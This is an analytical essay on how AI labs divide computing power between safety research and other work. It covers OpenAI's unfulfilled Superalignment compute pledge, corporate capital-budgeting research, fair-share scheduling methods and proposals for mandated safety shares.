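Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations. It says their access to internal processes, systems and data will be comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as those in the September post, which include compute allocation. Mark Zuckerberg has also said that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, according to Ghaffary, though that is not a promise to let them work inside Meta.

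With that access, an evaluator could start by checking that the log is complete, comparing it with invoices from the cloud suppliers and with the output of the scheduling software. Outside estimates are too imprecise for this check. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is so wide that the company could leave a tenth of its chips out of the log and still report a plausible total.

Checking the labels takes more judgement. An evaluator could pick jobs labelled as safety at random, read the code, talk to the owners and find out whether the results went into the next commercial model. Two competent evaluators may still disagree about a mixed project, but they could report how often they would have chosen a different label from the original. Evaluators could also choose which weeks to sample.

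Some of the most useful checks cover things that safety's share of computing power doesn't measure, such as how long safety jobs wait in the queue, how often the lab interrupts them for a training run, and whether evaluators get chips before or after a launch. To check staffing, an evaluator could compare a lab's count of safety posts with its payroll and ask a sample of safety staff what they did last month.

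METR has already done a similar review on a different question. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview researchers, and in November METR concluded that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that METR was free to reach its own conclusions and that the review was separate from the plan for embedded evaluators. Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

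That argument is much weaker for the share that goes to safety. A rival would learn very little about how to train a model from hearing that 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety. Descriptions of individual projects could reveal more, but evaluators could read those in private and publish only the percentage, the rule behind it and the number of labels they disputed.

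## What became of OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Less than a year later, it closed the team it had created for this research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI said it was still keeping its promise. The promise was worded loosely enough that both statements could be true.

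### The pledge and the team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced the Superalignment team, which was to find out how to make a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of the previous alignment team joined, according to a post by Leike cited in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

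OpenAI stated the promise in two ways in its announcement. In the opening summary, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same amount "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute.

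OpenAI's plan relied on vast amounts of compute to run an automated alignment researcher, which the company wanted to make roughly as capable as a human one. The company also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods could detect them.

The promise helped OpenAI keep its staff. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool" when he spoke to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of the company's history. Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. The commentator thezvi quotes their findings at length in *OpenAI #16*.

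People soon repeated the promise without its qualifications. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Both left out the words "secured to date", and the newsletter also presented the whole amount as the team's.

### The refused requests

The main account of what happened next is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team received its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team's allotment never came close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

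Researchers who needed more compute between the quarterly meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their budget. Leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

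A team so far below its promised share would seem to have had a strong claim on flex compute, which was a kind of reserve. But one source said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. Without one, a manager could refuse a request and not know whether that broke the promise.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The same source said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

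Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned after a staff revolt, but Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said access to compute got worse after this. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

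These accounts are compatible, since a shortage can begin early and get worse. But if the early shortage was serious, Sutskever's loss of power can explain only part of what happened, and OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promised compute.

### The end of the team and OpenAI's replies

Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

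Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and set out their view of safety work. Kahn writes that they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That view is defensible, but it differs from the research programme OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman (US Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking if it did, and the actual percentage if it did not.

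Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer without giving one.

The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would give at least a fifth of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023 (the post is reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*). This commitment was much broader than the original, which promised the compute to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had described its work on misuse and the safety of current models as separate, existing work. Under Altman's wording, the classifiers that screen ChatGPT conversations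 could count towards the 20 per cent.

### The figure of 1 to 2 per cent

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz, whom thezvi quotes, that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute rather than the promised fifth. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed that the company kept better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

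The four may include some of Kahn's six, so the two articles may have fewer than ten sources between them. Everyone quoted on the figure was on the team or close to it, and most researchers want more chips than they have. But Kahn's sources risked their jobs or their shares by talking to him, and Leike complained under his own name. There is good evidence that the team got far less than a fifth, but weaker evidence for the exact figure, because OpenAI has never published its internal records. Outsiders would also need those records to find out whether other teams used compute on the same problem.

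On Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023, a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have been about 20,600 H100-equivalents, or more than 800 for each of the team's last 25 members. One to 2 per cent would have been roughly 40 to 80 each. The team's repeated requests for compute suggest that it could have used more than 80 chips per person. OpenAI could argue that so small a team had no use for a fifth, and perhaps it could not have kept 800 chips per person busy, but the team was also supposed to grow.

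According to the same New Yorker article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Murati took part in decisions on the team's requests. If the account is accurate, one of the people dividing the compute did not feel bound by the promise, which matters more than the percentage.

### Later changes to OpenAI's safety teams

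OpenAI also dissolved its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Both sides say senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on particular risks, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

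There is no evidence in this dispute that safety lost compute or posts, and nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW points out that specialists may be more useful beside the engineers building the models than in a central team whose warnings others can ignore. But the change makes a safety budget harder to track, because the compute for one kind of risk may now be part of a larger team's allotment. The head of research may also now control safety's compute.

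### How large was the promise?

OpenAI did not specify whether it was promising a fifth of its chips or a fifth of the chip-hours they provide. A share of the chips would last as long as the chips did, while a share of one year's chip-hours could be used only once. OpenAI also did not define "secured", which could cover only the chips it was already using in July 2023 or also include capacity it had ordered for later.

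Suppose a lab's compute triples every year, using 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over four years, or 40 in total. The table compares three ways to read a promise of 20 per cent. The percentages are shares of the lab's total compute for each year.

| Year | All compute | A fifth of every year's compute | A fifth of the first year's chips, kept for four years | A fifth of one year's use, spread over four years |
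|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 (20%) | 0.2 (20%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 (20%) | 0.2 (6.7%) | 0.05 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 (20%) | 0.2 (2.2%) | 0.05 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 27 | 5.4 (20%) | 0.2 (0.7%) | 0.05 (0.2%) |
| Total | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.8 (2%) | 0.2 (0.5%) |

The most generous interpretation of the promise would provide 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The difference between 20 per cent and 2 per cent comes entirely from growth in the lab's compute. If its compute stayed constant, a fifth of the first year's chips would still provide a fifth of its compute in the fourth year.

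OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than in this example. A fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023 is 1.2 per cent of its estimate for the end of 2025. The promise always covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", and a reader who thought it included later compute would have been badly misled within two years.

The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. The last schedule would take very little of a growing lab's compute. In the example, the lab could give safety nothing for three years and then deliver all 0.2 units required under the smallest reading with 0.7 per cent of its compute in year four.

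If OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its July 2023 chips from the start, the reports describe a clear breach. They are less conclusive if it promised a fifth of one year's compute, spread equally over four years. The team would then have been due 5 per cent of a year's compute, at the 2023 level, each year. If OpenAI's total had tripled by the time the sources made their estimate, this would have been 1.7 per cent of the new total, which is within the range they gave. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the end, nobody can establish a breach before July 2027, when the four years run out.

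Whether OpenAI can still keep the promise also depends on who was supposed to receive the compute. Closing the team in May 2024 made the promise impossible to keep if the compute was for that team, but not if it was for research on superintelligence alignment by any team. The second reading fits the full text better, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the summary mentioned the new team and the compute in the same sentence, and OpenAI called the team its main bet. A share of 1 to 2 per cent on old chips is hard to reconcile with that, even if the promise was never for the team alone.

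### Who could enforce it

In the announcement, OpenAI did not name anyone to count the compute, report on it or settle disputes. Leike could appeal to Murati, but she was one of the executives involved in refusing his team's requests. Sutskever was on the board for the first few months, but no one from the team was on it after he left.

Several employees resigned, but speaking about their reasons was risky, because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which it could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. The people who knew most about the team's compute therefore had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. The company later told the senators that it would not enforce such terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

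Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders, which came to trial in spring 2026, did not test whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge either. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the company's charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

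## What does corporate budgeting teach about dividing scarce resources between units?

OpenAI's Superalignment team could get compute through the quarterly budget or by asking for more between budget meetings. Many large companies also have both a formal, scheduled process for allocating resources and a quicker, less formal one. Economists have studied how companies allocate money through both, and computer scientists have studied how to share machines among competing users. Most of the economic research concerns units that earn revenue, so some of it applies poorly to a safety team.

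### The yearly cycle

In an ordinary budget cycle, top management sets targets, units bid for resources, the two sides negotiate, and top management approves a plan. During the year, finance staff compare results with the plan and ask managers to explain large differences, which accountants call variances.

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses internal documents to describe this cycle at a European conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units. In January, unit heads start looking for investment opportunities for the next three years. They negotiate with their division heads in February, and the executive board settles a three-year outlook in April. Detailed planning for the coming year begins in June, and the board approves the final budgets in October or November. Every unit fills in the same forms, and finance staff at headquarters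 check the figures.

A unit with an approved budget can make small purchases freely, but for a large one it must send the board a memo on the reasons, risks and alternatives, with a calculation showing that the investment will earn more than it costs. The board also considers looser criteria, such as the project's fit with the company's strategy and the reputation of the manager behind it. This second stage is faster and less formal than the initial budget approval. Units that had fallen short of their profit plans spent less of their investment budgets.

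*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of chief financial officers at diversified Western European companies. Of the 992 companies contacted, 115 replied, more than half of them from German-speaking countries. Headquarters had the final say on major investments at 97 per cent of the companies, yet on average about 40 per cent of capital spending went ahead without its explicit approval. Companies delegate partly because headquarters knows less, and 71 per cent of the respondents agreed that divisional managers were better informed about their own businesses.

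A lab's top managers likewise know less than its researchers. A safety team with its own allotment can try a small experiment without first explaining it to someone who runs a product.

### Padded bids

Units at the conglomerate invested less than their approved budgets 83 per cent of the time. Powerful and weak managers padded their budgets alike. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that companies pay managers to lie when they tie bonuses to meeting budget targets. Such a manager negotiates for an easy target, and may push sales into the next year once this year's bonus is safe or out of reach. Jensen wanted pay to rise steadily with results, regardless of the target, so that nobody would gain by misstating what a unit could do.

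The companies in Hoang and colleagues' survey used other defences. They demanded a higher return than they needed, tied divisional managers' pay to the whole firm's results, and relied on figures that are easy to verify. Relying on such figures would handicap a safety team, since a product manager can point to sales, while the benefit of safety research may be that an accident doesn't happen, which is hard to verify.

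Padding a request is more wasteful with chips than with money, because unused chip-hours can't be saved. Management may respond by cutting every request by a fifth, but this penalises honesty. If two teams each need 1,000 chips, the one that asks for 1,000 gets 800 and the one that asks for 1,250 gets all it needs. Comparing requests with each team's usage last quarter is a better check, though a team that knows about it can run worthless jobs to keep its usage up.

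### Alternatives to the yearly plan

Zero-based budgeting does not use last year's budget as the starting point. Peter Pyhrr developed the method at Texas Instruments around 1970, and Jimmy Carter introduced it in the US federal government later that decade. Managers describe each activity as a minimum package and a series of additions, and their superiors rank the packages from all units and fund them in order until the money runs out. A safety team would have to state what it could do with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 chips, which is more informative than a single request. But the method takes a lot of paperwork, and somebody still has to rank safety packages against product packages. Long research projects also risk losing their funding every year.

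With a rolling forecast, managers update their plans every month or quarter and always look the same distance ahead, often four to six quarters. This suits a lab whose supply of chips changes during the year. But if managers use the forecast to move resources as well as to predict needs, they also have more chances to cut a team. OpenAI reassessed its budget every quarter, which did not help the Superalignment team.

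Staged funding gives a project enough for its next step and makes the rest conditional on the result, as venture capitalists do with young companies. A safety researcher might get enough chips to test a method on a small model, and many more if it works. This limits the loss on a bad idea, but the milestones need to be chosen carefully. An experiment showing that a safety method fails on large models is useful, and a rule that rewarded only success would end the work that found the problem. Staging makes little sense for an evaluation that has to finish before a launch.

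### Picking winners

A company that moves resources among its units runs what economists call an internal capital market. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, explains how this can create value. A bank can refuse a loan, but headquarters can also take funds from one project and give them to a better one. Stein calls this "winner-picking", and it can help even when the company cannot raise more money. His model implies that it may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects, and an AI lab fits that description quite well.

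In the notation of Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), a unit with productivity θ turns an investment *I* into output θ*k*(*I*), where each addition to *I* adds less than the one before. Headquarters gets the most from a fixed total when the last addition is worth the same in both units:

θ₁*k*′(*I*₁) = θ₂*k*′(*I*₂)

Suppose *k*(*I*) is the square root of *I*, there are 100 chips, and the second unit is twice as productive as the first. Total output is highest, at 22.4, when the first unit gets 20 chips and the second gets 80. An even split produces 21.2, about 5 per cent less. If the second unit is five times as productive, an even split loses about 17 per cent. Misallocation therefore reduces output more when the units differ more in productivity.

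Labs have no agreed measure of θ for safety research, and revenue does not provide one. Suppose safety and product work are equally productive, so that each should get 50 chips, but managers believe safety is worth half as much. The same rule then gives safety 20 chips, so undervaluing safety by 50 percent cuts its allocation by 60 percent. Managers could make this error while choosing winners in good faith.

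There is evidence that headquarters favors the most promising units when resources are short. In *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, Giroud and Mueller studied what happened when one plant's investment opportunities improved. Companies that were short of funds took capital and workers from their other plants, especially those that were less productive, outside the company's core industries or far from headquarters. Productivity across these companies rose. Companies with ample funds did not shift resources away from their other plants.

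Frontier labs are short of compute, so they resemble the first group. When a new model or a large customer offers a good return, a lab has to take chips from other work, and a team with no revenue and no part in the next product is an obvious candidate to lose them. Measured productivity would rise even if the company had given up something valuable that the measure leaves out.

The prospect of losing resources also affects how people work. *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) presents a model in which managers value the funds they control. If headquarters can give one unit's earnings to another, the first unit's manager has less reason to earn them. The loss of effort can outweigh the gain from putting the funds to better use. In a survey by Hoang and colleagues, about 43 per cent of financial officers agreed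 that their divisional managers would act more entrepreneurially if they ran independent companies.

A safety team earns no money, but it can save compute by writing more efficient code. If management takes away the saved compute every time, the researchers will soon stop spending time on efficiency.

### Lobbying, and payment in resources

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term "influence activities" for the time and effort that managers spend trying to sway decisions from above. In a 1992 model they built with Margaret Meyer, managers with poor prospects in their divisions lobby headquarters not to shrink their units. According to Scharfstein and Stein's summary, headquarters isn't misled and still invests correctly, so the only loss is the managers' time. A company can reduce this loss by fixing some allocations in advance, because people seldom lobby over a decision that is already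 settled, but it then responds more slowly when circumstances change.

Lobbying seems to be common. In Hoang and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that divisional managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. The assumption that headquarters sees through this lobbying is harder to accept for an AI lab. If a team says it needs 5,000 more chips to study deception in models, the chief executive may have no independent way to judge the claim, and could discount an honest request as easily as accept an inflated one.

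Scharfstein and Stein explain how lobbying can also distort investment. Their chief executive oversees two divisions. Each division manager divides his time between productive work and improving his prospects elsewhere, for instance by speaking at industry conferences. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting the work, so he spends more time on his prospects. To keep him, the chief executive has to satisfy this condition:

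*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

Here *w* is his extra pay, γ is the fraction of his division's output that he enjoys as a private benefit, and *g*(*r*) is what he could get elsewhere after spending *r* hours on his prospects. The chief executive can raise either his pay or his division's investment. His pay comes from a budget that she could use for other things she values, while the investment budget must be spent on equipment for one division or the other. She therefore prefers to compensate him at least partly with equipment for his division, so the weak division gets more than it should, although shareholders would rather she used cash.

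Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales made a similar prediction in 2000 from a different model, in which headquarters favours the weaker division because this makes that division cooperate better with the stronger one. In data on American companies, they also found that diversified firms invested relatively more in weak lines of business, and relatively less in strong ones, than specialised firms did. Economists call this pattern "socialism" inside the firm. It was strongest where a firm's lines of business differed widely in their prospects, and the firms that misallocated most tended to have the lowest market values.

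Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998) reports that the misallocation was stronger where top managers owned little of the company. This supports the view that the misallocation comes from a conflict between the chief executive and the owners. Of the 165 conglomerates in the study, only 53 were still independent diversified companies by 1994.

Judith Chevalier pointed out a weakness in the evidence in 1999. Researchers compare a conglomerate's divisions with specialised companies, but the two may differ in ways that could explain how the divisions invest. Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein addressed this by following the same divisions before and after they left their conglomerates. The divisions' investment responded less to opportunities before they left. This is a better test, although companies choose which divisions to spin off and when.

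Read literally, these models predict that a lab will give its safety team too many resources, since a team without revenue looks like a weak division. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the chief executive subsidizes the weak division because she would lose something she cares about if its manager left. A safety lead whose departure would not delay the next product has much less bargaining power.

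AI labs do compensate staff with resources, though. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute when she was about to leave, and Jan Leike called OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute a retention tool. A lab can lose its reason to honour a promise made to retain people once they have left or no longer have better options elsewhere.

### Who benefits from a windfall?

Glaser and colleagues also tested whether a manager's power affects what a unit receives. They compared planned and actual investment at the conglomerate's 20 units from 2002 to 2006, when 43 people served as unit heads. Headquarters sold stakes in other companies eight times in that period. The sales took place in six quarters and raised an average of €938 million in each of those quarters. The units' budgets did not include this money, so any extra investment afterwards reflected decisions made outside the regular budget cycle.

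The study used six indices of power and connections. One combined a manager's years at the company, years in senior posts and time spent working alongside future board members. Another measured similarity to the chief executive, including whether the two had attended the same university. A third averaged these two. The other three were based on survey questions, such as whether the manager had lunch with the head of the division.

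Managers' power had no detectable effect on planned budgets, but it had a large effect on investment after a windfall. When power is measured by the career index, a manager a quarter of the way up the ranking raised investment by 2 per cent of its normal level after an average windfall, while one three quarters of the way up raised it by 39 per cent. The other indices gave similar or larger differences. *Opening the black box* (2013), the published version of the study, reports that the more powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse. Better projects therefore do not seem to explain why these managers got more.

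Managers told the researchers that approval was easier to get when the company had a lot of cash. Units could not use money that another unit left unspent in its regular budget, but they could all seek a share of a windfall, so a manager who held back would lose out to colleagues. Padded budgets let a unit invest much more during a windfall and still stay within its approved total.

This evidence comes from one company, and only 20 of the 43 managers answered the survey. But the contrast between the two stages is useful, because the same managers had influence in one and apparently none in the other. Procedure probably explains the difference, since the regular budget had standard forms, several rounds of review and a fixed calendar, while the board handled windfalls as they came.

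Labs also get windfalls of computing power when a new data centre opens, a training run finishes early, or management delays a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 to improve its security. The conglomerate's experience suggests that if nobody decides beforehand who gets the extra computing power, it will go to whoever has influence with the chief executive. OpenAI's flex compute was also outside the regular budget, and most of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's requests for it failed more often after Sutskever lost his influence. Glaser and colleagues recommend rules for windfalls, which a lab's budget committee could write before the next delivery of chips.

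Windfalls had no effect on the conglomerate's spending on research and development, whoever ran the unit. Glaser and colleagues explain that this money mainly pays the salaries of scientists and engineers, who are hard to hire at short notice. The same is probably true of safety staff, but compute is more like the conglomerate's capital spending, because managers can move chips within days. After a windfall, a safety team could keep all its staff while every other researcher gets more chips.

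### Last year's figure and the even split

Budgets also change less than they should. In a 2012 McKinsey article, Stephen Hall, Dan Lovallo and Reinier Musters compared how more than 1,600 American companies divided capital among their businesses from 1990 to 2005. The correlation between one year's allocation and the next was 0.92 on average, and 0.99 for a third of the businesses.

Lovallo, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Resource re‐allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, examined how the amount of reallocation relates to profitability. BRG's *Resource Reallocation Capabilities in Internal Capital Markets* (2020) gives the sample as several thousand firms over 18 years. Profitability rose with reallocation up to a point and then fell. Nearly all the firms were below that point, so most seemed to move too little. This is only a correlation, and profitable companies may find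 it easier to move money.

Budget inertia protects a safety team that already has a good allotment, but it hurts a new team, which starts with no share. If the allotment is a fixed number of chips rather than a percentage, the team's share shrinks as the lab adds chips, as it did under OpenAI's promise.

Managers also tend to divide resources evenly. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that this habit partly explains why strong divisions subsidize weak ones, and that conflict between headquarters and divisions explains less than earlier researchers had thought. Psychologists have found the same habit in people who spread their savings equally over whatever funds are on offer. The outcome then depends on how someone has drawn up the list of options, an effect called partition dependence.

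A committee has 100 units of compute to divide among pre-training, post-training, product, infrastructure and safety. If it starts from equal shares of 20 and moves each one halfway towards the amount it thinks is right, safety gets 13 units even if the committee thinks it should get 6. If the lab then makes safety part of research, safety no longer gets its own equal starting share from the committee. If the lab instead lists alignment, evaluations and safeguards separately, each gets an equal starting share, and the total for safety rises. A lab can therefore change how much compute safety gets by regrouping its teams, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much safety needs.

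Some companies deliberately divide resources more evenly. *Socialism and Intrafirm Asset Allocation* (Joerg, Loderer and Roth, 2005) surveyed Swiss firms and found that they, especially the smaller ones, departed from the best allocation for the sake of internal fairness. In doing so, they considered a manager's rank and past use of resources but not past performance. Many of Hoang and colleagues' respondents also said that their allocations were more even than financial criteria would suggest. The most important reason was that an allocation sends a message to people inside and outside the company. That reason would apply to an AI lab too, since staff would infer something about its priorities from a visible cut to safety, whether or not management intended it.

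They also found that when headquarters distrusts a division's managers, it tends to limit the division's investment to the cash the division generates. A safety team generates no cash, so this rule would give it nothing. Hoang and colleagues also found that financial officers give great weight to whether a unit has the staff to carry out a project, so a safety team with unfilled posts may also fail to get the chips it requests.

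### Quotas and internal markets for chips

A quota is the simplest way to share a computer. Each team may use up to a stated number of chips, and a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run and when. Most schedulers can lend a team's idle chips to another team and reclaim them when the owner submits a job. If the scheduler has to wait for the borrower's job to finish, a safety team with a quota of 2,000 chips may get far fewer on the day it needs them.

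Under a quota, management also learns little about how badly each team wants the chips. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009), by Murray Stokely and colleagues, describes how Google tried to find out with prices. Teams bid internal money for long-term use of bundles of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. A simulated auction raised the price of any over-subscribed resource round by round until demand no longer exceeded supply. Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters.

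In early results, teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Some paid a large premium to stay where they were, which showed how hard it would have been to rework their software. Under fixed quotas, Google would have learned this only from the teams' own claims.

Prices help match jobs to machines, but they do not determine how much internal money each team should have. If a team's budget depends on the revenue it brings in, product teams will outbid safety. If management issues the money, it decides safety's share and can later change that share without changing the safety team's balance. For example, if safety holds 10 of 100 credits and management doubles everyone else's, safety's 10 credits will buy about 5 per cent of the compute instead of 10 per cent.

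### Peer review at public computing centres

Public supercomputing centres have a different problem, because the scientists who use them often pay nothing. Researchers apply once a year to the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme for time on the department's largest machines, at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Panels of scientists judge the value of the proposed work, and the centres check whether the applicants' software can use such large machines well. INCITE allocates about 60 per cent of the time. The rest goes to a separate programme for the department's own priorities and to a reserve that the centres' directors distribute as they choose.

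Some centres also reclaim hours that a project has not used by a set date. This discourages teams from requesting more than they need, but it penalises those whose experiments are late for a good reason.

This arrangement fits a safety team's needs better than anything in the research on conglomerates, since the projects earn no revenue and experts judge them on their merits. Officials first decide how large each pool of time will be, and reviewers then compare the projects competing for it. A lab could do the same by setting aside compute for safety research and letting people who understand the work choose among proposals. But yearly applications would be too slow for a lab that releases several models a year, and outside reviewers would need access to confidential plans.

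### Dominant resource fairness

Computing jobs need memory and processors as well as accelerator chips, and the proportions vary from job to job. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ali Ghodsi, Matei Zaharia and colleagues proposed giving all users equal fractions of their dominant resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest fraction of.

In one example, a system has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. One of B's tasks takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are B's dominant resource.

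Let A run *x* tasks and B run *y*. The method makes *x* and *y* as large as possible under these conditions:

- Processors: *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9
- Memory: 4*x* + *y* ≤ 18
- Equal dominant shares: 2*x*/9 = *y*/3

The last condition gives *x* = 1.5*y*. Substituting this into the first gives 4.5*y* ≤ 9, so *y* is 2 and *x* is 3. A therefore runs three tasks and B runs two. Together they use all 9 processors and 14 of the 18 gigabytes, and each has two thirds of their dominant resource. Both run more tasks than they could with half of each resource, which would allow 2.25 for A and 1.5 for B.

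Ghodsi and colleagues proved that, under their method, every user does at least as well as with an equal share of each resource, and no user would prefer another's allocation. No user can gain more without someone else losing. Users also cannot gain by misstating what their tasks need, which is an advantage over the budgets that Jensen criticised. But the proof covers only the mix of resources that a task requires. A team can still exaggerate how much its tasks matter, though the method does not factor in importance.

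The method also allows weights. If B has a weight of 2 and A has a weight of 1, B's dominant share must be twice A's. The table shows three choices, assuming that users can run fractions of a task.

| Weights (A to B) | A's tasks | B's tasks | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 92% | 46% |

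If A is a safety team, its dominant share can be 40 per cent or 92 per cent depending on the weights, and the method has worked correctly in both cases. Somebody has to choose the weights, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set to another.

Even with equal weights, someone has to decide who counts as a user. Suppose chips are the only scarce resource and every team wants more than it can get. A lab that counts one safety team and three capability teams as equal users gives safety a quarter of the chips. If each capability team then registers as two users, safety gets a seventh.

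## How large should the safety share be, and what should it be taken from?

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Outside proposals would give safety between a quarter and a third, though of different totals, and most give little reason for the exact number. They also tend not to specify whether the extra chips should come from serving customers or from capability research, a choice that any budget requires.

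### The proposals

Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These budgets cover salaries as well as compute, and ethical use includes more than preventing serious harm, so a lab could meet the target while giving safety research much less than a third of its research compute.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes several US regulations. One would require frontier labs to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. Both minimums are examples rather than the result of a calculation.

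The safety minimum would start at around 5 per cent, low enough that little harm would result if labs spent it all on capability research. It would rise to 25 per cent once the rules were producing safety results without much capability progress. Labs would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage labs from passing off capability research as safety work, because they would be funding research that their competitors could also use. But labs won't want to use their newest production code in experiments they have to publish, so the research may be less relevant to their best models.

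Most of this plan's immediate effect would come from cutting capability research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, too, customers receive 51 per cent of compute and capability research 20 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent includes idle chips and safeguards, so that figure isn't a target for safety research.

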